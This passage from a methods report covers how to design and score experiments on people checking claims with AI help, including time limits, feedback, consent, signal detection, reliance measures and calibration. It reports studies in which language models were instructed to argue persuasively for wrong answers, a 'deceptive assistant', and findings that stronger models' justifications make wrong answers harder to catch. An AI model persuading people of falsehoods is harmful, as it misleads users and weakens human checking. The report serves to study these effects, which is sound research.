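How a study treats unfinished answers can matter more than the length of the time limit, as the court study by Worledge and colleagues shows. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that marked each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant lines of the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly selected some of them to receive the assistant.

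The main comparison uses 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it, and students with the assistant spent 26% less time per requirement.

When the ten minutes ran out, the software marked any unanswered requirement "satisfied". The 204 reviews involved 1,428 checks in each group, and only 89 of these concerned a real defect, so that answer was usually right. Someone who answered nothing and let the time run out on every case would have scored 94%, the same as the students with the assistant.

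Separating the two kinds of error shows that the assistant was still useful. Judging by the published rates, students with the assistant wrongly rejected a requirement about 76 times and missed about 14 defects, compared with 144 wrong rejections and 22 missed defects for the other students. Someone who marked every requirement "satisfied" would have missed all 89 defects.

The rule for unfinished items can distort a comparison if one group runs out of time more often. If 10% of checks are unfinished without the assistant and 2% with it, marking them "satisfied" adds about 9.4 percentage points to the first group's accuracy and 1.9 to the second's. Counting them as wrong adds nothing. Switching rules would therefore change the gap by 7.5 points, more than the improvement that Worledge and colleagues found. Their students were slower without the assistant, so marking unfinished checks "satisfied"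 probably raised those students' accuracy and can't easily explain the assistant's advantage. It would have made them look worse at catching defects, because a check marked "satisfied" by default misses any defect.

A cap can also hide time savings. The published figures imply that students without the assistant took just under six minutes per case on average, so most had time to spare. Staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases average about four minutes. As Worledge and colleagues point out, a shorter cap might have widened the accuracy gap, but if both groups had used all their time, there would have been no difference in speed to measure.

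Participants should also be told what will actually happen when time runs out. Warren and colleagues' instructions warned that an unfinished response would not count, but in the procedure they describe, people had to decide when time ran out. Anyone who believed the warning may have hurried for no reason. The invented team tells judges that the evidence will disappear after three minutes and that they will then have to choose "true" or "false". The team marks the trials where time ran out in its data file, so it can check whether its results depend on them.

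### What time pressure does to reliance

Several experiments from before 2025 tested how time affects people's use of AI advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) suspected that when people see an AI's answer first, they stay too close to it. They found that crowdworkers stayed less close to the AI's answer when they had more time. In a second experiment, they gave people extra time on the cases where the AI was least confident. This helped when the AI was unsure and wrong, as long as people also got an explanation, but overall performance was about the same as when the time was divided in other ways.

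Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 crowdworkers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. For a third of the reviews, a right answer earned a bonus only if given within 30 seconds, though people could still answer after that.

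People took 20 seconds per review on average with the time limit and 30 without it, so they hurried more than they had to. Accuracy fell slightly. Among those who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, the limit made people less likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. They seem to have weighed the advice less carefully, rather than simply followed it more. Haduong and Smith think that people leaned on the AI to save time, and one participant described doing so, but people who simply followed the AI more would have corrected more of their mistakes when it was right.

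Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a ten-second timer, though the experts could still answer late. The timer made them rely more on the AI. The experts also tended to accept a wrong estimate from the AI when it resembled their own earlier mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

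These studies used very different tasks, and none involved reading evidence about a factual claim. But they show that a time limit can change both how people treat an AI's advice and how often they are right. Results from a study with a 30-second cap may therefore not apply to people who have ten minutes.

Recorded times can't replace experiments like these. In the study by Tabach, all the writers had access to a chatbot, but some had been warned that software would scan their work for AI text. Judges picked the warned writer as the human in 48% of the fastest quarter of answers and in 55% to 57% of the slower ones. The slower judges may have been more careful people who would also have done better than the others in ten seconds, so the difference doesn't show that reading for longer helps.

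In fact-checking, slower verdicts can easily be less accurate even when extra time helps, because judges may spend longer on harder claims. For example, they might spend 30 seconds on easy claims and get 90% right, but 90 seconds on hard claims and get 60% right. Conversation length raises the same problem. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people who talked longer with an AI advisor were slightly less likely to be persuaded. Talking longer may have helped them resist, or people who disagreed may have kept talking.

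The invented team could test whether its results depend on time by giving half the judges in each condition 30 seconds and the other half three minutes. But detecting a six-point change in the gap between A and B would take about four times as many judges as detecting a six-point gap. The team can't afford that many, so it records how long judges take and uses those times only for description.

### Telling judges whether they were right

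Researchers also have to decide whether judges learn the right answer after each claim. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback in their third experiment, in which 420 students answered reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them. About half the students got this advice in a conversation with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the advisor either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Half the students learned the right answer after each conversation, and the others never did.

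The fifth conversation was the test. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students clearly learned from the advisor's record when they got feedback, and did not learn from it otherwise. The difference between 38% and 48% without feedback could be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what learning would produce.

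The students in the 67% were following a wrong answer, so the figure is not a success for feedback. They had learned that the advisor was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues argue that trust in AI advisors mostly starts high and falls when people see mistakes. But the gap between 67% and 38% here is probably too large to be chance, and it suggests that feedback on a good record can also build trust.

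Their first two experiments gave a similar result on questions where students were unsure. With feedback, the advisor persuaded 95% of students in the last conversation if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

Students without feedback did notice some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But rejecting a wrong argument didn't make them more careful with the next one. A likely reason is that they never found out they had been right.

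The effect of a track record may also depend on the kind of advisor. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

In a study with many trials, feedback therefore means that the study tests learning as well as evidence. In condition B of the invented study, if the model is right on 90 of the 120 claims, each judge sees about 15 right verdicts and five wrong ones, in random order. About a third of judges will see no mistakes in the first four claims, and about a quarter will see at least two. With feedback, these two groups would treat the remaining 16 claims differently just because of the order. Their average accuracy would combine early trials,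 before feedback had shaped their trust in the model, with later trials, after it had.

Judges given feedback would also learn the error rate that the researchers had chosen. The AI was wrong half the time in the studies by Warren and colleagues and by Haduong and Smith. Judges who learned this would be right to distrust it, but that much distrust would be excessive with a product that is wrong one time in twenty.

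Withholding feedback avoids both problems, and it resembles the many situations in which users never find out whether an answer was right. But researchers then learn little about people who use a system daily and sometimes catch its mistakes. A team interested in those people should give feedback to a random half of the judges, plot the results by position in the sequence, and make the system's error rate realistic.

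A compromise is to give feedback only during practice. Haduong and Smith used two practice reviews, one where the AI was right and one where it was wrong, and told people the answers, so everyone knew before the real trials that the AI could be wrong. The invented team does the same in conditions A and B, where the practice evidence supports the right answer once and the wrong answer once. Judges in the baseline practise on the same two claims without evidence. Nobody gets feedback on the 20 real claims until the end.

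### Paying for right answers

Money can make people try harder, but extra effort helps only if they can do the task. In the experiment by Haduong and Smith, a right answer normally earned a bonus of $0.50. For a third of the reviews, a wrong answer also cost $0.80. This penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but accuracy hardly changed. Without help, people judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, so looking longer may not have helped much. A penalty could help more when people have a document that settles the claim, because it would give them a reason to read it.

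Payment also affects how often judges choose "cannot tell". Suppose a study pays $0.50 for a correct verdict, deducts $0.80 for a wrong one and pays nothing for "cannot tell". A judge who is right with probability *p* expects to earn 0.5*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*) dollars by giving a verdict, which is positive only if *p* is above about 62%. A judge who is 60% sure and wants to maximise earnings would therefore choose "cannot tell", but would give a verdict if wrong verdicts cost nothing. As a result, two studies that offer the same answers but different payments can report very different shares of undecided judges.

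Warren and colleagues paid every participant a flat £4.50, about £9 an hour. A flat fee lets people earn more per hour by rushing, which probably does the most damage in the conditions with the most to read. The invented team pays a fair hourly rate based on the pilot times, plus a small bonus for each correct verdict, on the same terms in all three conditions. It offers no bonus for speed, because that would add the time pressure that its three-minute limit is meant to avoid.

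### Consent and debriefing

Some participants in these studies will leave believing something false unless the researchers correct it. In the invented study, a judge in condition B reads about five arguments for a wrong verdict, which across 84 judges makes about 420 readings of persuasive text that the team knows is wrong.

The consent form has to warn people without revealing which items are false. Jones and colleagues told participants that the study needed some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. In the instructions, they also said that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The university's ethics board approved the procedure. The invented team has less to hide because its model's mistakes are genuine, so its consent form can repeat the notice that judges see beside the evidence.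 The warning about mistakes may make judges more sceptical than ordinary users, but this is acceptable for the sake of honest consent.

Afterwards, Jones and colleagues explained what the advisor had been doing and gave each participant a list of all the questions with the correct answers, and an address for any concerns. The list is the important part because people who are told only that some of the information was false still don't know which beliefs to drop, and may start to doubt the true claims as well.

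If a study misleads judges and explains this only on the last page, people who quit early won't see the explanation. The study by Tabach implied, misleadingly, that one writer in each pair had worked without AI. In that study, 251 people judged at least one pair but only 76 sessions reached the end, so about 175 people would not have seen an explanation on the last page. The invented team therefore puts a "leave the study" button on every screen, which takes people to the explanation, and uses the recruitment site to send the explanation to anyone who closes the window instead.

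If participants are corrected immediately, early ones can pass the answers on to later ones. Waiting a few days would do little harm for claims about baseball, but could do serious harm for a false claim about a medicine. The invented team corrects everyone immediately and keeps recruitment short. The judge who believed the paragraph about Joe Torre sees the claim again, marked "false", with Torre's correct ranking and a link to the page that confirms it.

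## Scoring accuracy and reliance

Suppose the invented team finds that judges in condition A, who read ranked passages, accepted 75% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones. Judges in condition B, who read the language model's argument, accepted 85% of the true claims and 35% of the false ones. Each condition has 840 judgements on true claims and 840 on false ones. Adding the true claims accepted to the false claims rejected gives 630 + 630 = 1,260 correct judgements in A and 714 + 546 = 1,260 in B, so accuracy is 75% in both conditions.

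The judges made different mistakes, though. Those in A accepted 210 false claims, and those in B accepted 294. An editor who wants to keep false claims out of print would prefer A, but someone who mainly wants to avoid rejecting true claims would prefer B.

The tie also depends on the even split between true and false claims. If 90% of the claims were true and judges behaved the same way, A would still score 75%, but B would score 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 65% = 83%. If 90% were false, B would score 67%. The lie-detection paper *Deceptively simple* describes the same problem.

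### Separating ability from a lean towards "true"

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, replaces percent correct with two numbers. It assumes that each claim, along with any evidence, gives the judge an impression of how true the claim is. True claims seem truer on average than false ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The judge answers "true" whenever the impression is above some threshold.

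*Sensitivity*, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of true and false claims, in standard deviations. A judge who can't tell them apart has a *d*′ of 0. *Response bias*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. When *c* is negative, the threshold is low and the judge says "true" readily. If *H* is the share of true claims that judges accept and *F* is the share of false claims that they accept, then

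*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(75%) is 0.67.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Percent correct | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Condition B | 85% | 35% | 75% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

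The gap of 0.07 in *d*′ is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 0.10 even if all the judgements were independent. The gap of 0.33 in *c* is about seven times its standard error on the same assumption, and would still be clear after allowing for repeated judgements by the same people. This suggests that judges were about equally good at telling true claims from false ones with either kind of evidence, but that the model's arguments made them more inclined to say "true".

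Judges may accept too many claims because the model does. Suppose the model is right on 90 of the 120 claims, but calls 86 of the 120 true, 58 correctly and 28 wrongly. Judges who tend to follow it will also accept too many. Repetition is another possible cause, since an argument for a claim usually restates it. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes a theory in which repeated statements are easier to process, so people are more inclined to call them true without knowing any more about them.

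Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether some of them shared a given theme. Some had no help, and others had help based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor *d*′ differed significantly between the conditions. However, compared with people without help, *c* was 0.19 lower for people who saw only the AI's recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in *c* from those without help.

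This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may not have been harmful. People without help leaned strongly towards answering that the theme was absent, so a lower threshold brought those with help closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on how often the theme was present and which mistake is worse. Each person also completed only 20 trials, so real differences in *d*′ could easily have gone unnoticed.

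The sign of *c* depends on what the researchers treat as the signal. In this report's examples, the signal is a true claim, so a negative *c* means participants lean towards answering "true". *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) treats a lie as the signal, so a negative *c* there means they lean towards answering "lie".

### Problems with calculating *d*′

Calculating *d*′ separately for each judge often fails because *z* is infinite when a proportion is 0% or 100%. Each judge in the invented study sees only ten true claims. If every judge in condition B has an 85% chance of accepting each one, about one in five of them will accept all ten (0.85¹⁰ = 20%).

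*Can lies be detected unconsciously?* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of accepted claims and 1 to the number of trials before calculating each rate. Accepting 10 claims out of 10 then counts as 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%, which gives a *z* of 1.69. Accepting 100 out of 100 gives a rate of 99.5% and a *z* of 2.58. A perfect judge therefore appears more sensitive in a longer study.

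Pooling everyone's answers first, as in the table above, avoids infinite values but usually makes *d*′ too low. Suppose one judge accepts 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and another accepts 50% and 5%. Each has a *d*′ of 1.64. Pooled, they accept 72.5% of true claims and 27.5% of false ones, which gives a *d*′ of only 1.20, so the difference in their thresholds looks like poor judgement.

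Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend estimating everything in one mixed-effects model of the answers themselves. Its core is

probability of answering "true" = Φ(*d*′*x* − *c*),

where Φ is the reverse of *z*, and *x* is ½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. The model lets judges and claims vary, as the invented team's planned analysis does, and estimates for judges with few trials borrow information from the rest. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of how people judge headlines, uses a model of this type. The invented team can run it beside its planned analysis of correct verdicts.

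### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Sensitivity and bias describe how people judge claims, but not how they respond to the system's mistakes. For that, the team divides the claims by whether the model in condition B reached the right verdict, then compares accuracy on each part with the baseline. Suppose it finds:

| | Model right (90 claims) | Model wrong (30 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
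| Baseline | 62% | 54% | 60% |
| A: passages | 79% | 63% | 75% |
| B: model's argument | 86% | 42% | 75% |

On claims the model got wrong, judges in B were 12 percentage points less accurate than judges without evidence. This drop is the measure of over-reliance. On claims the model got right, judges in B were 24 points more accurate, but they still misjudged 14% even though the right verdict was on the screen, which is a sign of under-reliance. The passages in A helped judges on both sets of claims.

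Judges in B gave the model's wrong verdict 58% of the time, but judges without evidence gave the same wrong answer 46% of the time, so only the 12-point difference counts as over-reliance. The estimate of over-reliance is about half as precise as the estimate of overall accuracy because it uses only a quarter of the judgements.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance and found no agreed method. Ten simply counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten used a first verdict, which people gave before seeing the advice, to calculate two rates:

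- *relative AI reliance* is the share of people who switch to the right answer when their first verdict was wrong and the AI is right;
- *relative self-reliance* is the share who keep their answer when their first verdict was right and the AI is wrong.

In the COVID-19 debate study, these rates were 74.7% and 49.3% when the consultant argued against the judge's first verdict. They show changes that the invented study can't detect because it collects only one verdict per trial, but they leave out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't tell whether those people relied on the AI at all.

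People can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two causes by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best cases.

Suppose a judge and an AI disagree on ten claims. Given the information on the screen, the AI has a 90% chance of being right on five of them and a 30% chance on the other five. Following the AI only on the first five would produce eight right answers on average. A judge who follows it on seven claims could average at most 7.2, and would average only 5.4 if they picked the seven at random. Following the AI too often loses 0.8 right answers, and choosing the wrong cases loses 1.8 more. A warning that makes people generally more sceptical could recover some of the 0.8, but recovering the rest of the loss would take evidence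 that helps them recognise the AI's mistakes.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar separation by applying signal detection to the advice, with correct advice as the signal. A neutral response bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If the AI is more accurate, people do better when they lean towards accepting its advice. Some apparent over-reliance can therefore be reasonable.

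### What the split can get wrong

Dividing claims by whether the system's final verdict is correct ignores the quality of its evidence, a weakness that Jain and colleagues acknowledge in their measure. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT assessed a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false but gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A judge who read these details could get the right answer from an explanation that this division counts as wrong. Among judges who correctly rejected a wrong explanation when they had no passages, 40.7% gave this kind of contradiction as their reason.

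A partial solution is to have people rate each explanation's facts separately from its verdict, without seeing how the judges answered. The team could then check whether the judges' accuracy falls mainly when the facts are wrong as well as the verdict.

Claims that the system gets wrong may also be harder for people to judge. In Si and colleagues' study, judges who saw only passages scored 79% on claims where ChatGPT's unseen explanation was right and 54% where it was wrong. Missing evidence may have hurt both the judges and ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 80.4% of the time when the passages contained everything needed and 67.6% of the time otherwise. Judges who saw the explanation scored 87% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, but attributing that whole gap to the explanation would overstate the harm of a wrong verdict.

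Comparing each part with the baseline accounts for differences in how hard the claims are without help, but people may still rely more on any advice when a claim is hard. Researchers can test this by having the model argue for the right answer to some judges and the wrong answer to others on the same claims, as Liu and colleagues did. The drawback is that these assigned wrong arguments may differ from a model's natural mistakes.

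### Passages against explanations

Si and colleagues used 200 claims, half of them true. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the same ten passages that judges saw in the passage condition. Its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without passages.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but splitting the results by ChatGPT's verdict shows how differently the five displays worked:

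| What judges saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing judges arguments for both sides removed the over-reliance, but also most of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim, as it did about Joe Torre's ranking, so judges often had to choose between two plausible texts. They got some help when ChatGPT failed to argue for opposite answers as instructed. In 26.9% of their reasons, judges said that both texts supported the same answer.

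People given both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than people given passages alone (2.7 minutes), so they seem to have read the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they were still 11 points less accurate than people given passages alone. Si and colleagues conclude that combining the two offers no benefit over passages, but with 16 people per condition, the study can't rule out a modest gain or loss.

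Even the finding of over-reliance is less certain than it appears. Each judge saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, and the fall in accuracy from 49% to 35% has a standard error of about eight points, judging by the published spreads. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Jain and colleagues' larger study had similar results and is better evidence that wrong explanations make people less accurate.

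### How accurate the system has to be

Explanations helped more than passages when ChatGPT was right and did more damage when it was wrong, so the better display depends on how often the system is right. Let *p* be that share. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations would win when

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) > 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*).

The left side gains 8 points for each claim the system gets right and loses 19 for each it gets wrong. The two sides are equal when the share of claims the system gets right is *p* = 19/(8 + 19), or about 70%. ChatGPT got 78% right, not far above this, so the two displays had nearly the same overall accuracy.

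The 70% break-even point is rough, because changing the 8-point gain and the 19-point loss by one standard error each can move it to anywhere from about 45% to 90%.

If the system were right 95% of the time, the same calculation would have judges scoring about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. But the accuracies in the table come from GPT-3.5, whose mistakes included obvious contradictions. A stronger model will probably make fewer of these, and people may find its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

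Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found signs of this. They measured how well a rater can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification, then averaged accuracy over the groups. A rater who accepts every answer therefore scores 50%, even if the model is usually right.

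Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of these models' wrong answers. Further training had a similar effect in one small model. When the model had been through supervised training, its justifications helped raters catch 71.7% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had missed without the justification. After the model was also trained on human preferences, they caught 60.2%.

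Most of this evidence comes from language models acting as raters. Zhu and colleagues compared these raters with 19 students on 40 maths answers and found moderate agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification, so the justifications did not clearly help them. These results may not apply to people checking factual claims.

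In the worst case, judges would never catch a wrong explanation from a stronger model. If the other accuracies stayed the same, the break-even point would then rise from 70% to 87%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, judges would still reach more correct verdicts from explanations than from passages.

That doesn't settle which display to use, because the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. In this worst case, judges with explanations would accept all five of the system's wrong verdicts in every 100 claims, while judges with passages would make about 2.3 mistakes on those five claims. If the system's mistakes are more dangerous than other mistakes, as they might be in medicine, passages could still be better. Stronger models can also find better passages, which would improve the passage display.

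### When acceptance looks right

Irons and colleagues tested a similar choice with 162 people in three groups of 54. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The first three rows of this table come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from its averages.

| | Full text | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
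| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers detected (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

To derive the bottom row, let *h* be the share of right answers that people accept and *d* the share of wrong answers that they detect. Then

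accuracy = 0.7*h* + 0.3*d* and acceptance = 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

For explanations, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 41%. The figures are approximate because the 30% is an average and some participants were missing data on individual articles after exclusions. They are consistent with Irons and colleagues' own test on the wrong answers, where people with explanations did significantly worse than either other group.

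Overall accuracy, by contrast, did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .08). People who read explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, but someone who saw only the overall result could conclude that explanations save time without any drawback.

Acceptance rates can also mislead. The full-text group accepted 71.5% of the answers, almost exactly the share that was right, but it accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. The passage group accepted only 64.7%, which looks like under-reliance. It did reject more right answers, but it also caught the most errors.

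Converting the derived rates into signal detection measures gives a *d*′ between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. The response bias *c* is about −0.35 with the full text, −0.07 with passages and −1.16 with explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have mainly affected how willing people were to accept an answer, rather than how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The *d*′ for explanations is the least certain, because a small change in an acceptance rate near 98% makes a large difference to *z*.

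The way Irons and colleagues produced and described the explanations probably increased acceptance. They asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would "check the answer". In some cases, the model instead explained why an answer was wrong. Explanations from a model instructed to check the answers might have helped people catch more errors, so the 41% applies to one-sided justifications that people took for independent checks.

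Accuracy was similar in all groups for simple answers, such as where a study took place, but for lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full text. A study with only short, simple claims could therefore miss this difference.

Explanations would look better on percent correct if fewer answers were wrong. If 10% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the derived rates imply an accuracy of about 92% with explanations, 89% with the full text and 84% with passages. The group with explanations would have the highest accuracy but would still miss about 60% of the wrong answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, so researchers should publish the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

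### Weighing accuracy against time

Faster checking is a benefit only if the extra mistakes cost less than the time saved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this into a break-even cost:

break-even cost per mistake = time saved per task / extra mistakes per task.

In Irons and colleagues' study, people with explanations spent 20.4 seconds less per answer than people with the full text, but made about 4.9 more mistakes per 100 answers. They therefore saved about 416 seconds for each extra mistake (20.4 / 0.049). If all mistakes take equally long to deal with later, explanations are worth using when that time is less than about seven minutes per mistake. If only accepted errors matter, explanations lead to about ten more per 100 answers, and the limit falls to about three and a half minutes. Fixing the consequences of a wrong entry in a medical database would probably take far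 longer.

The calculation isn't needed when one system makes people both faster and more accurate, as the assistant did for reviewers in Worledge and colleagues' court study. In Si and colleagues' study, people checked each claim a minute and a half faster with explanations than with passages, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Explanations are therefore the better choice unless mistakes caused by the system are worse than other mistakes.

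Irons and colleagues' times call for some caution because they cover only correct judgements. By the derived rates, about 85% of the correct judgements in the explanation group were acceptances of right answers, compared with 74% in the full-text group. If people accept answers faster than they reject them, this difference makes judging with explanations look faster than it is. A study team should report the time for all judgements, including wrong ones.

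Time savings can also depend on whether the AI is right. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with or without an AI assistant. A deceptive assistant saved them 24.1% of their time on long videos, less than a helpful one did. On short videos, it made them 1.5% slower than people without help, perhaps because some grew suspicious and checked. Si and colleagues' judges, however, spent about the same time on right and wrong explanations, which suggests they usually didn't notice when an explanation was wrong.

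People who trust a system too much can look especially efficient. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs that contained nine figures each. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures on average than when it gave the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may not react as strongly, but the result shows why time savings are hard to interpret without a count of mistakes.

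The choice of average matters because a few judgements take much longer than the rest. A tool can slow people down slightly on most tasks but save so much time on the longest ones that the total falls. Lijo recommends comparing total times, which suits an employer who pays by the hour. Someone interested in a typical user's experience could also report the median.

### Correcting for many comparisons

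The invented team has six measures: percent correct, *d*′, *c*, over-reliance, under-reliance and time. With three pairs of conditions, it could make up to 18 comparisons. If the conditions did not differ and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The measures overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

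The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons. The *Holm–Bonferroni* method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant.

Irons and colleagues used Holm's method to correct for six comparisons of accuracy on simple and complex answers. For complex answers, the difference between the full text and explanations had an uncorrected *p*-value of about .004, judging by the published test statistic. Holm's method multiplies this by six, giving about .02, which is still significant. The difference between the full text and passages had an uncorrected *p*-value of about .017, which the method multiplies by five, giving .08, which is no longer significant.

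Si and colleagues mention a Bonferroni correction, but the ten *p*-values in their main results match uncorrected one-sided tests. With two-sided tests and a correction for ten comparisons, three findings remain significant: passages and explanations each improved accuracy over the baseline, and participants were faster with explanations than with passages. The finding that arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance is no longer significant, as its *p*-value rises from .009 to about .18. That result is promising but needs a larger study.

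The same caution applies to patterns that researchers notice afterwards. In Si and colleagues' explanation condition, slower judges were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.54. With 16 people, that correlation has a *p*-value of about .03 on its own. But it is the largest of the five the paper reports, one per condition, and after correction for multiple comparisons it could easily be chance.

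The invented team doesn't need to correct its main comparison, because it chose to compare accuracy between A and B before collecting any data. It found no difference in accuracy. It didn't plan to compare response bias (*c*), so it should report the difference in *c* as exploratory, even though that difference would remain significant after correction for all 18 comparisons. A second study with new claims could then make response bias the main measure.

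## Testing whether confidence tracks accuracy

Judges in conditions A and B of the invented study were right equally often, but an editor who uses their verdicts also wants to know which ones to trust. If judges are more confident when they are right, the editor can print the confident verdicts and have someone recheck the rest. This doesn't work if the evidence makes judges just as confident in their mistakes.

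*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. When judges are well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. Judges can be good at one and bad at the other, so a team has to measure both.

### How to ask for confidence

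Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had people rate their confidence from 1 to 5 as they solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. By the end, average confidence was 3.81 and 48.8% of the answers were right. It's hard to say how overconfident these people were, because 3.81 is not a probability. Dividing it by 5 gives 76%. Treating 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% gives 70%, or more if 1 is instead treated as the chance of guessing correctly. People may also use the scale differently, giving different ratings to the same level of confidence. Ratings like these can show whether confidence is higher in one condition than another, or higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but they can't show calibration.

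Confidence given as a percentage can be compared with accuracy, provided that people know what it is a percentage of. On a true-or-false claim, a guess is right half the time, and anyone who thinks their answer has only a 30% chance of being right should switch to the other one. Sensible answers therefore run from 50% to 100%. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, someone who is guessing may well enter 0%, meaning "I have no confidence in this". Researchers who read that as a probability would take it to mean that the answer is certain to be wrong.

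The invented team avoids the problem by asking "How likely is it that your answer is right?" with a slider from 50% ("I'm guessing") to 100% ("I'm certain"). If there were four possible answers instead of two, the scale would have to start at 25%.

Other researchers collect the verdict and the confidence with one slider. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used a slider from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true) and did not let people leave it at 50%. A judge who chose 20% was calling the claim false with 80% confidence. Using one slider prevents contradictory answers, but someone with no idea has to choose 49% or 51%, so their recorded verdict means very little.

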